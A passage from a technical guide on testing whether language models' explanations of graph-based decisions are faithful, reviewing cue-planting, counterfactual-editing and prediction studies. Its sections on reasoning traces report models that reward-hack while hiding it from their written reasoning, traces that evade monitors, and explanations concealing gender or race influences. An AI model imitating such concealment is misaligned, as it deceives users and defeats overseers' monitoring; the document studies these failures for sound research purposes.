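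Language models are trained on many kinds of text, so a paper with one citation instead of three is unlikely to confuse them. A prompt with no title, abstract or neighbours is riskier, because the model may ask for more information instead of naming a category. That reply counts as a failure to give the original answer, so it lowers *v*(none) and raises the sum of the Shapley values. Since *v*(none) enters every part's score, the developer should record how often this happens.

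Replacing a neighbour with an unrelated paper keeps the prompt looking normal, but the replacement can mislead the model, as random neighbours misled o4-mini on Cora. Deletion also changes the positions of the remaining papers in the prompt, which can matter. Patel and colleagues found that MaxShapley, using Claude 3.5 Haiku to rate the sources, matched human annotations better when the relevant sources came first, so they shuffled the sources before every call. Shuffling neighbours in the same way averages out the effect of position, but the scores then no longer describe the specific order that produced the user's answer.

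## Testing whether stated reasons are faithful

The repeated queries that measure influence can also check a model's explanation of its own answer, such as the claim that P1's title and abstract mattered most. If changing the labels of the cited papers changes the answer in most runs, that claim is wrong or leaves out something important.

A developer can test whether a model's stated reasons are faithful by planting a misleading cue and looking for it in the explanation, editing one fact at a time, or checking whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model's other answers. Most of the evidence comes from tasks without a graph.

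### Planting a cue

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), an early demonstration of unfaithful explanations, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts and found that the models' explanations did not reveal how these features affected their answers.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe a typical version of the test. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, notes the answer and picks one of the other options at random. The researcher then asks again, starting the prompt with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." If the model switches to B, its explanation passes only if it mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava ran this test on three small open models, with another language model as the judge. At least 80% of the explanations failed. When the hint was a line of metadata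 or a black square beside the suggested option, nearly all failed.

The library's developer could add "The head librarian thinks this is Machine Learning" to the prompt for P1. Suppose the model returns "Machine Learning" in 30 of 100 runs without this cue and 75 of 100 with it, and never mentions the librarian. Because outputs vary randomly between runs, about 30 of the 75 answers would probably have come up anyway, so the cue accounts for roughly 45 and only about that many explanations should be counted as unfaithful.

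There is also disagreement about what an omission means. Zaman and Srivastava argue that any short explanation has to leave things out, so one that omits the cue may be incomplete and still report other influences correctly. To test this, they drew 128 samples per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* explanations mentions the cue. If *c* of *n* explanations mention it, that chance is

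$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With the professor's hint, it reached almost 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B at *k* = 16, but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. With the metadata and the black squares, extra samples hardly helped.

The distinction matters for research on how models work, but less for users, who normally see one explanation. If one explanation in ten mentions the cue, there is about a 41% chance that at least one of five sampled explanations will mention it, yet nine users in ten still read an explanation that doesn't. If the cue decided the answer, those nine have been misled, whether the omission was due to brevity or something worse.

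Cue tests are also becoming less informative. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne and colleagues point out that the test works only if the cue changes the answer, and that newer models increasingly resist such cues. If a model ignores the cue, the developer has nothing to check. Even when a model passes, the result covers only the planted cue, and the real influences on a decision may be different. Researchers also use cues to study reasoning traces, where the same limits apply.

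### Editing one fact at a time

Researchers can test faithfulness by editing facts already in the prompt instead of adding an artificial cue. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 runs. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it again chose the woman, in 70% of runs. Its explanations mentioned age, personality and skills, but never gender.

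Their method turns this into a score, and needs only an API that returns text. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and writes versions in which one concept is different or missing. The effect of a concept *C* on question *x* is the average change in the distribution of answers *Y* over the edited versions *x′*:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(Y \mid x')\,\|\,P(Y \mid x)\bigr), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

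Here *m* is the number of edited versions, and *D*<sub>KL</sub> is zero when two distributions are identical. Matton and colleagues then measure the rate at which the model's explanations cite the concept as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between effects and citation rates across all the concepts in the question. It is 1 if the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects, and negative if they tend to cite concepts with smaller effects more often.

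Suppose the model classifies P1 as Computer Vision in 70% of runs and as Machine Learning in the rest. The developer removes one kind of information at a time, with these invented results:

| Information removed | Computer Vision after removal | Effect | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels of cited papers | 30% | 0.339 | 10% |
| Titles of cited papers | 60% | 0.023 | 40% |
| P1's abstract | 65% | 0.006 | 100% |

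The correlation is −0.78. The explanations always cite the abstract, which has little effect on the model's decisions, and rarely cite the labels, which have the most. The table is more useful than the correlation because it shows what the explanations leave out.

Matton and colleagues tested three API-only models, with 50 responses to each version of a question. They used 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The brackets contain 90% credible intervals.

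| Model | Social-bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank these models, all of which are now old. The individual cases are more informative. One question described a rich man checking an oven's temperature and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asked who was "generally incompetent". GPT-4o almost always chose "undetermined" and cited the ambiguity of the question. But when Matton and colleagues removed the references to the men's wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help. His behaviour was no less ambiguous than before, so ambiguity cannot have been the whole reason. Safety training probably makes the model more cautious when a question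 mentions social status, but its explanations never cited status.

In a medical case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations would have led a doctor who relied on them to check the wrong evidence. They always cited the patient's vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, but never her mental status on arrival, which had the largest effect of any concept, at 0.32.

These effects are hard to estimate from few samples. If a category never appears in 50 original answers but appears once after an edit, the formula gives an infinite effect. Matton and colleagues therefore fit one statistical model to the whole dataset, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size. This makes the estimates more stable, but the score for one question then depends partly on the other questions.

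### Removing the words a model names

A simpler check is to ask the model which words mattered most, delete them and see whether its answer changes. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, applied this check to two open models built on Llama 2. When they asked the smaller model for the most important word in a tweet and removed it, the predicted sentiment changed in only 12% of cases.

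That figure should not be judged against 100%, because many tweets may contain no single word that could change the prediction. Doi and colleagues also used leave-one-out, with the model's probabilities, to find the most influential word. On a sample of 1,000 tweets, removing that word changed the prediction 34% of the time, compared with 12% for the word the model chose. The model's choices were clearly poor even against this fairer standard of 34%. In a citation graph, where neighbours often duplicate one another's evidence, removing even the most influential neighbour could change the prediction less often still.

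Training on the influential words raised the smaller model's pass rate on tweets to 30%. It also improved other kinds of explanation, such as rewriting a sentence to reverse the prediction. Users of an API-only model can't train it this way unless the provider offers fine-tuning.

### Predicting the model's other answers

A good explanation should let its reader predict what the model would do in a similar case. If a bank's model rejects an applicant "because of short employment", the reader should expect a different answer for an otherwise similar applicant with a long employment record. Mayne and colleagues built their test on this idea, and it is the most extensive test so far to include recent API-only models.

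The test has four steps:

1. The model under test answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a related question, the counterfactual, which differs in one or two facts.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the original question, the answer and the counterfactual, and predicts how the first model will answer the counterfactual. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
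4. The first model answers the counterfactual, which shows whether each prediction was right.

Let Acc<sub>without</sub> and Acc<sub>with</sub> be the predictors' accuracy in the two conditions. The score is the normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, which means the explanations removed 30% of the errors that predictors made without them. An NSG of 1 means predictions became perfect, 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative value means they made predictions worse.

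Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used seven tabular datasets covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. A template turned each row into a short description, and the model had to choose between two answers. For six datasets, the counterfactual was another row of the same table that differed in at most two features. The researchers took 1,000 pairs from each dataset and averaged the results over five predictors: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

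Explanations from all 18 models helped the predictors. The NSG ranged from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, which corresponds to accuracy gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. An explanation counted as highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
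| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The smallest models did worst, but beyond a modest size, larger or more capable models did not reliably give better explanations. Longer reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score only slightly and made no clear difference for GPT-5.2. Newer, stronger models such as GPT-6.2 Astra therefore may not explain themselves more faithfully.

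Without an explanation, the predictors too often assumed that a changed fact would change the answer, and part of the gain came from correcting this error. When the answer stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change in 35.4% of cases without the explanation and 18.2% with it. The two strongest predictors made this mistake less often and also gained less. Their NSG, calculated from the published accuracies, was about 23% to 24%, compared with 33% to 36% for the other three. The score thus depends on the predictor as well as the explanation, and a very capable predictor might learn less from the same text.

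### When an explanation misleads

GPT-5.2 gave a misleading explanation for its choice in a dilemma about a self-driving car with failed brakes. The car could continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people. But when the researchers swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill four women in the car, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch.

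A reader of either explanation would have expected the car to continue in both cases. Only the genders changed, so the switch suggests that gender influenced the choice. But each model answered each version only once, so a developer should repeat both versions, as Matton and colleagues did with the nurses, before claiming that a particular model's explanation hides a bias.

In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, citing mainly her executive job. It predicted the opposite for a Black, divorced woman with the same job. The explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, so it omitted at least one influence. Both facts changed together, so it is unclear whether race, marital status or both affected the prediction. Changing several facts at once can reveal interactions that single edits miss, but the developer then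 has to change each fact separately to find the cause. Across the income dataset, changes in race, sex or age did not make highly misleading explanations more common.

The rate of 5.8% to 15.1% may include pairs that all five predictors would have gotten wrong even without the explanation. In those cases, the explanation failed to help but did not cause the error. Randomness in the model's answers also contributes to the rate. For two open models, Mayne and colleagues collected many answers to every counterfactual and calculated the best possible score, which a predictor would get if it always chose the most likely answer. This was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual scores for both models were about 35%, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

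The NSG varied widely by subject. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, meaning that its explanations made predictions of its choices less accurate. For Claude Opus 4.5, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 16.8 points when the model reported high confidence in its answer and by 8.9 points when it reported medium confidence. The other closed models showed the same tendency, although high confidence did not mean that answers were more often correct.

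### Does a model know its own reasons?

Explanations might help predictors only because they contain sensible remarks about the subject. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, another model's explanation | Advantage in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
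| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

One pair of explanations shows where the advantage comes from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a certain employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized her short time at the company, while Sonnet 4.5's emphasized her low salary for someone of her age and education. In the counterfactual, she had been there longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet 4.5 still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly guessed each model's counterfactual answer when they read that model's explanation, and guessed wrong when they read the other model's.

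The advantage therefore shows that a model's explanation contains some information specific to that model, beyond its answer. The advantage was statistically significant in every family, including Gemma 3, whose models write no reasoning trace, so it cannot come only from access to a trace.

But most of the benefit did not depend on self-knowledge. Even for GPT-5, which had the largest advantage, explanations by other models delivered almost nine tenths of the gain. The rest doesn't require a model to observe its own computation either. If GPT-5.2 has learned that new employees often leave, that belief could shape both its prediction and its explanation. Two people with different beliefs about employees would show the same pattern without special insight into their own minds.

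The comparison also leaves out a strong competitor, an observer who has studied the model whose answers the predictors had to guess, as a developer can with a few hundred queries. Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-explanations contain information that outside observers cannot obtain, but the other models they tested were explaining their own answers and had not studied that model. A fairer test would give predictors either the self-explanation or measured effects, such as "removing the salary changes the answer in 60% of runs".

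The comparison of a model's self-knowledge with an outsider's view comes from *Looking Inward* (2025). Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models did, but only on simple tasks. A model could pass this test by working out its answer and reporting a property of it, without knowing why it gave that answer.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested knowledge of reasons more directly, by giving models preferences that the researchers already knew. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats. Every option had five attributes, such as ceiling height, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character always chose the option *o* with the higher score

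$$U(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i$$

where *ω<sub>i</sub>* is the weight and *o<sub>i</sub>* the normalised value of attribute *i*. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character, without ever showing them the weights. They estimated the weights the models had actually learned from 50 new choices per character. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

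The stated weights had a correlation of 0.54 with the learned ones for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Without the fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats cannot explain the result. After further training on the correct weights for half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Plunkett and colleagues report that this training also improved the models' accounts of preferences that the researchers had not instilled.

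These results are evidence against the view that models can only invent reasons. Even if a model has no record of how it reached a decision, as Herrewijnen and colleagues argue, the training that shaped its choices evidently also shaped its descriptions, so the descriptions could still be partly accurate. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspect.

A correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation in the learned weights unexplained. The weights also describe a general policy in an artificial setting where attributes simply add up. A model could accurately describe how it usually weights titles and neighbours and still be wrong about its reasons for the P1 decision. A developer can use the same method without fine-tuning by asking the model how much weight it gives to a paper's text and to its neighbours' labels, then estimating both weights from the model's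 answers to a few hundred varied prompts.

### Objections to changing the input

Plunkett and colleagues compared choices with stated weights. All the other tests here compare answers to different prompts. Herrewijnen and colleagues (July 2026) consider such comparisons unsuitable for judging self-explanations because they rest on assumptions that do not hold for language models.

They object that identical prompts can produce different answers and explanations. They also argue that models react to changes that should not matter, such as spacing, capital letters or punctuation, so two inputs that look almost the same to a person may not be similar for the model. Finally, they object that a model can ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. Some models still predict a sentiment after every word expressing one is removed. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that unnatural inputs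 can provoke refusals, and that text written by another model may contain patterns the tested model can exploit.

Repeated sampling and natural counterfactuals, such as the table rows that Mayne and colleagues used, answer some of these objections:

| Objection | Does repeated sampling help? | Do natural counterfactuals help? |
|---|---|---|
| Random outputs | Yes, if there are enough runs | No |
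| Sensitivity to wording | No | Partly, if a template keeps the other words fixed |
| Answers from memory | No | No, and public data may make it worse |
| Artificial inputs | No | Yes, if the records are real |

Randomness is mainly a problem of cost, because reducing its effect takes repeated runs. With 50 runs per version, as in the study by Matton and colleagues, a large effect is easy to see. Mayne and colleagues ran each version once, which is enough to estimate an average over 7,000 pairs but not to judge a single explanation.

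Repeating a test many times can show that an edit changes the answer, but not whether the content or the wording caused the change. Even deleting a comma might change the answer consistently. The developer therefore needs control edits that preserve the meaning, such as reordering the neighbours or replacing "category" with "field". An edit to the content counts as influential only if its effect is clearly larger than that of the controls. Mayne and colleagues tried three versions of their instructions with Qwen3-32B and got an NSG between 26.3% and 29.9%, so the average was stable, though individual answers may have changed.

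Natural counterfactuals are best at avoiding artificial inputs because they are existing rows of a dataset. When Mayne and colleagues applied the method of Matton and colleagues to the cancer data, it produced a contradictory record, a patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. However, only five of the seven datasets contain real records, because the employee dataset is synthetic and a program generated the moral dilemmas.

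The hardest objection to answer is that the model may rely on memory. This partly supports the tests, since Herrewijnen and colleagues agree that an explanation may well be unfaithful if it credits text the model can do without. The problem is more serious when the model needs a fact in the prompt to trigger its memory. Deleting the title of a famous paper might change the answer because the model no longer recognises the paper, not because it had used the words in the title to judge the topic. Real public records increase this risk. Four of Gemini 3 Pro's explanations mentioned that the diabetes questions resembled a well-known dataset. Developers can reduce the problem by using private data or papers published after the model's training ended.

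Herrewijnen and colleagues don't discuss prediction tests, but the same objections apply, since those tests also compare answers to different inputs. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *NeuroFaith*. They argue that tests of inputs and outputs measure only whether a model is consistent with its own explanations, because the model might base its answer to an edited input on some other part of the text. They instead look for the stated concepts in the model's internal activations. When they gave Gemma 2 27B questions that required an intermediate fact, they found the fact it stated in its activations for 68.8% of its correct answers.

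API users cannot run that check, so they cannot rule out an explanation that predicts the right behaviour for the wrong reason. This is tolerable for many purposes. A rejected applicant mostly needs to know which changes would lead to a different result, and can learn that from testing inputs and outputs. Such testing is less adequate for a safety researcher who suspects that a model behaves well only when it is being tested.

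### Running the prediction test on a graph

In a citation graph, a developer won't find two papers whose abstracts differ in only one fact, the way two patients in a table can differ only in age. The developer can instead keep the target paper's text and change its neighbourhood. For P1, one version could replace P2 and P3 with two real Machine Learning papers from the library, and another could keep P2 and P3 but hide their labels. The text of every paper is still real, although the combination is artificial.

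Graphs that change over time offer natural counterfactuals. A reader's graph of saved papers may change by only one or two edges between Monday and Friday, and both versions are real inputs. The developer can ask the model for a recommendation and an explanation based on Monday's graph, then test whether the explanation helps predict its recommendation for Friday's graph. The prompts should leave out dates and anything else that changed between the two days.

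For node classification, the test could run as follows:

1. Pick several hundred papers. Ask the model to classify each one, and save the category and the explanation.
2. Create a related version of each prompt by changing one or two neighbours or labels. Small changes are best: for Qwen3-32B, the NSG fell as the counterfactuals moved further from the original.
3. Run each changed prompt about 20 times and record the most common category.
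4. Give a predictor the original prompt, the category and the changed prompt, without the explanation and then with it. Ask for the category the model will choose.
5. Calculate the NSG, separately for changes to text, labels and links.

If the explanation for P1 is "mainly the title and abstract", a predictor will expect the model to still answer "Computer Vision" after P2 and P3 are replaced. If the model then answers "Machine Learning" in 16 of 20 runs, the explanation has misled the predictor. Checking the reasons against the prompt by hand, as in Roy and Saifuddin's audit of ADHD diagnoses, would not reveal this, because P1's title is in fact relevant.

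Two more comparisons would make the result easier to interpret. The first is with a rule that always predicts the answer will stay the same. If most of a paper's neighbours share its category, replacing one will rarely change the answer, and this rule could be right 90% of the time, so the developer should include enough changes that do alter the answer. The second is with an explanation from a different model that chose the same category, which would show how much of the gain any sensible explanation would bring.

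The sample has to be fairly large. Suppose there are 100 pairs, and the explanations correct 14 predictions and spoil 5. Accuracy rises by 9 points, say from 0.70 to 0.79, for an NSG of 0.30. If *b* is the number corrected, *c* the number spoiled and *n* the number of pairs, the standard error of the rise is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

or about 4.3 points here, so the true gain could be close to zero. With 1,000 pairs and the same proportions, the standard error would be 1.3 points. Papers that share neighbours are not independent of one another, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

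A precise average does not show whether the explanation given to a particular person is faithful. If P1's author disputes the category, the developer should test that explanation on several changed versions of P1's prompt, with enough runs of each. At least one of the changes should be one that, according to the explanation, would not affect the category.

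## What written reasoning shows and omits

A model writes its reasoning trace before its answer, so the trace can influence the answer, unlike a justification written afterwards. Suppose P1 cited 60 papers instead of three. The model might count their labels in its trace, write "31 Computer Vision, 29 Machine Learning", and choose Computer Vision because of that count, so a miscount could change the answer.

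But the model still has the whole prompt available when it writes the answer, so anything in the prompt can affect the answer without appearing in the trace. For example, the count might have narrowed the choice to two categories, and the title of one cited paper might then have determined which one the model chose.

Much of the research on what traces reveal comes from AI safety, where researchers read them for signs that a model intends to misbehave. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend investing in this monitoring but warn that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. A monitor can flag a trace because of one incriminating sentence, even if the trace omits everything else. Someone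 who disputes a decision needs to know what led to it, so a trace that is good enough for a monitor may still be a poor explanation.

### Traces and their summaries

The largest American providers show customers at most a summary of the trace. For a prompt *x*, a trace *t* and an answer *a*, the process then has, in simplified form, three steps:

$$P(t \mid x)\;P(a \mid x, t)\;Q(s \mid t)$$

Here *s* is the summary and *Q* is the process that writes it. The answer does not depend on *s*, so the summary cannot have helped produce the answer. At best, the summary accurately reports another text that helped produce it.

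The model can leave an influence out of its trace, or the summariser can drop it from the summary that users read. Suppose the labels of the cited papers decide the answer in 100 runs. The model mentions the labels in 60 of its traces, and the summariser keeps the mention in 45 of those. A developer who tests only the summaries can find that 55 omit the labels, but can't tell that the model left them out in 40 cases and the summariser dropped them in the other 15.

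When an API returns only a summary of the reasoning, customers also can't edit the hidden trace to see whether the answer changes. They can paste an altered summary into a new prompt, but this shows how the model responds to that text, not whether the original answer depended on the original trace.

### Reasoning that stays unwritten

A trace may omit a step because the model did not need to write it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines this indirectly by measuring how well a model solves problems without any written reasoning and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains (controllability).

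Unwritten reasoning improved as the base model's perplexity fell. A base model is a language model that has learned to predict text but has not yet had further training, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts. For a text of *n* tokens *w*<sub>1</sub>, …, *w<sub>n</sub>*, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

A model's perplexity falls as it gives correct tokens higher probabilities, from 4 when each gets a probability of 1/4 to 2 when each gets 1/2. Lower perplexity is a basic goal of AI development, so developers are unlikely to give it up to keep traces informative. Some changes to model architecture also improved unwritten reasoning, and reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase controllability. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that more intelligent models will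 be harder to monitor through their traces.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence linking perplexity to unwritten reasoning. It also cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its intermediate results through the same layers several times and so can do more work before it writes each token. In Astra's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI acknowledges that the model's traces contain less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

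These studies did not involve graphs, but unwritten reasoning is probably common in node classification, which seldom requires written steps. Even GPT-3.5 classified Cora papers slightly better when it was not told to think step by step. A trace is more likely to matter in tasks with many intermediate results, such as following a chain of ten citations.

If the API allows it, the developer can switch reasoning off and compare the answers. If the model returns "Computer Vision" for P1 in 70% of runs both with and without reasoning, it evidently did not need the trace, although it may still have used it. If the share falls to 20% without reasoning, the trace probably contributed to the answer, but the test does not show which sentence mattered.

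### What training does to a trace

Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. A reward hack is a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended. The figures for this run come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which is quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

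During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46. The model was probably hacking more, but anyone who tracked only its vocabulary would have concluded that it was hacking much less.

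In a comparable run without visible reasoning, hacking terms appeared about as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. This was a small run and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Dragan and Popa cite it as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A penalty can have a similar effect without targeting any particular statement. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments on open models with a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its original behaviour during training. With this penalty, the models learned to hack while writing as if they were solving the problem, possibly because ordinary-looking reasoning stayed close to what the original model would have written and so incurred little penalty.

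Models also differ in how well they can control their traces. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any other current model, and that nobody noticed at its release because the relevant benchmark did not yet exist. A developer who switches models therefore can't assume the new traces are as informative as the old ones, though the finding doesn't show that Gemini 3.1 Pro hides its reasons in ordinary use.

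### Training a model to explain link forecasts

Ding, Huang and colleagues trained a model to reason in writing about graphs without rewarding the reasoning itself. Their paper, *Self-Exploring Language Models for Explainable Link Forecasting on Temporal Graphs*, presents ReaL-TG, a method for predicting which node a given node will contact next. They applied it to Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions about Wikipedia, Reddit, cryptocurrency and flight data. Nodes appear only as numbers, so the model cannot answer from what it remembers about them.

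For each question, the software first selects past links to include in the prompt. It follows random paths back in time from the node in question, favouring recent contacts, and includes the links of the 100 highest-ranked nodes. The model then writes its reasoning, followed by a set of predicted nodes *A*. If *V* is the set of correct nodes, the reward is the F1 score:

$$r = \frac{2\,|A \cap V|}{|A| + |V|}$$

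If the correct answer is node 12 and the model predicts nodes 12 and 40, the reward is 2/3. The model writes several replies to each question, and training compares their rewards. A reply with reward *r<sub>i</sub>* receives the advantage

$$\mathrm{Adv}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where *μ* is the average reward for that question and *σ* is the standard deviation. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four replies earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

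Every token in a reply, including the reasoning, receives the same advantage. Suppose one of the two correct replies accurately describes node 12's past contacts and the other invents a contact that never happened. The reward reinforces both equally. Over many questions, training may favor sound reasoning because it leads to correct answers more often, but the reward does not require the trace to report what drove the prediction.

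Averaged over six datasets, two of which were not used in training, the mean reciprocal rank of the predictions (a ranking score where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.375 to 0.552. GPT-5 mini scored 0.456, and Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger open model, scored 0.521. However, Ding and colleagues tested only questions for which all the correct nodes appeared in the prompt, and a real forecaster cannot know in advance whether they do.

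### Quality scores and faithfulness

Ding and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to judge the traces. It split each trace into individual claims about the graph and calculated the share that were correct. It also graded the logic and calculated the share of predicted nodes that the trace supported with correct claims. Ding and colleagues left GPT-5 mini out of this comparison, partly because its API provides only a summary of its reasoning.

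| Model | Correct claims | Logical consistency | Justified predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 0.683 | 0.700 | 0.653 |
| Qwen3-4B, after training | 0.885 | 0.880 | 0.732 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, after training | 0.702 | 0.710 | 0.674 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.878 | 0.950 | 0.820 |

Ding and colleagues call the first score "faithfulness", but it measures whether the trace describes the graph correctly, not whether it reports what drove the prediction. Suppose node 7 contacted node 12, then node 30, then node 12 again. The model writes in its trace that node 12 is both the most frequent and the most recent contact, and it predicts node 12. This trace would probably get full marks on all three measures. But the model might have chosen node 12 only because it was in the last line of the list. A developer could check by moving that line to the top, with its time unchanged, and running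 the prompt again, but none of the three scores involves such a change.

The smallest model's results show that moderate scores can mean little. After training, in many of its traces, it justified a prediction by claiming that the predicted link was already in the prompt, which is impossible because the prompt contains only earlier links. Ding and colleagues interpret this as guessing to earn the reward. Even so, the model scored slightly higher on all three measures than the larger Qwen3-4B did before training.

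Five human annotators also rated 50 traces from the trained 4-billion-parameter model. Their average scores were 0.885, 0.872 and 0.839, close to the judge's 0.909, 0.890 and 0.787 for the same traces. This suggests that GPT-4.1 mini is a reasonable judge of quality. But the annotators followed the same instructions as the judge, so their scores are no better evidence of faithfulness than the judge's.

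Quality checks are still useful for deciding what not to show. A trace that invents a link can mislead users about the graph, whatever caused the prediction. A trace can also fail to justify a prediction. Even after training, an average of about 27% of the nodes that the 4-billion-parameter model predicted had no adequate support in its trace, based on the score for justified predictions.

### Showing a trace to users

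Suppose the library displays a provider's summary under the heading "Why this category?" For P1, the summary reads, "The paper analyses medical images, and its citations confirm that it belongs in Computer Vision." The heading implies that the summary explains what caused the decision. "Summary of the model's reasoning" would be a more accurate heading, but many authors would probably still read the summary that way.

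The developer should therefore test the summary's main claims before displaying it. The tests for self-explanations, including the prediction test, also work on summaries. If testing shows that the citations influenced the choice rather than only confirming it, the library should tell the author. If the developer has no budget for testing individual decisions, showing which data the model received is safer than presenting an unchecked summary as the reason.

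A developer should also be careful about training a model to make its traces look acceptable. Suppose a lender fine-tunes a model on loan applications and penalises any trace that mentions the applicant's postcode. Google's training run suggests that the model could learn to stop mentioning the postcode while continuing to use it. Applicants and auditors would then lose a clue that the postcode mattered. To prevent the model from using the postcode directly, the lender has to remove it from the prompt. It should then check the rest of the applicant's transaction network, since payments to local shops could reveal much the same information.

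## Explaining answers drawn from a knowledge graph

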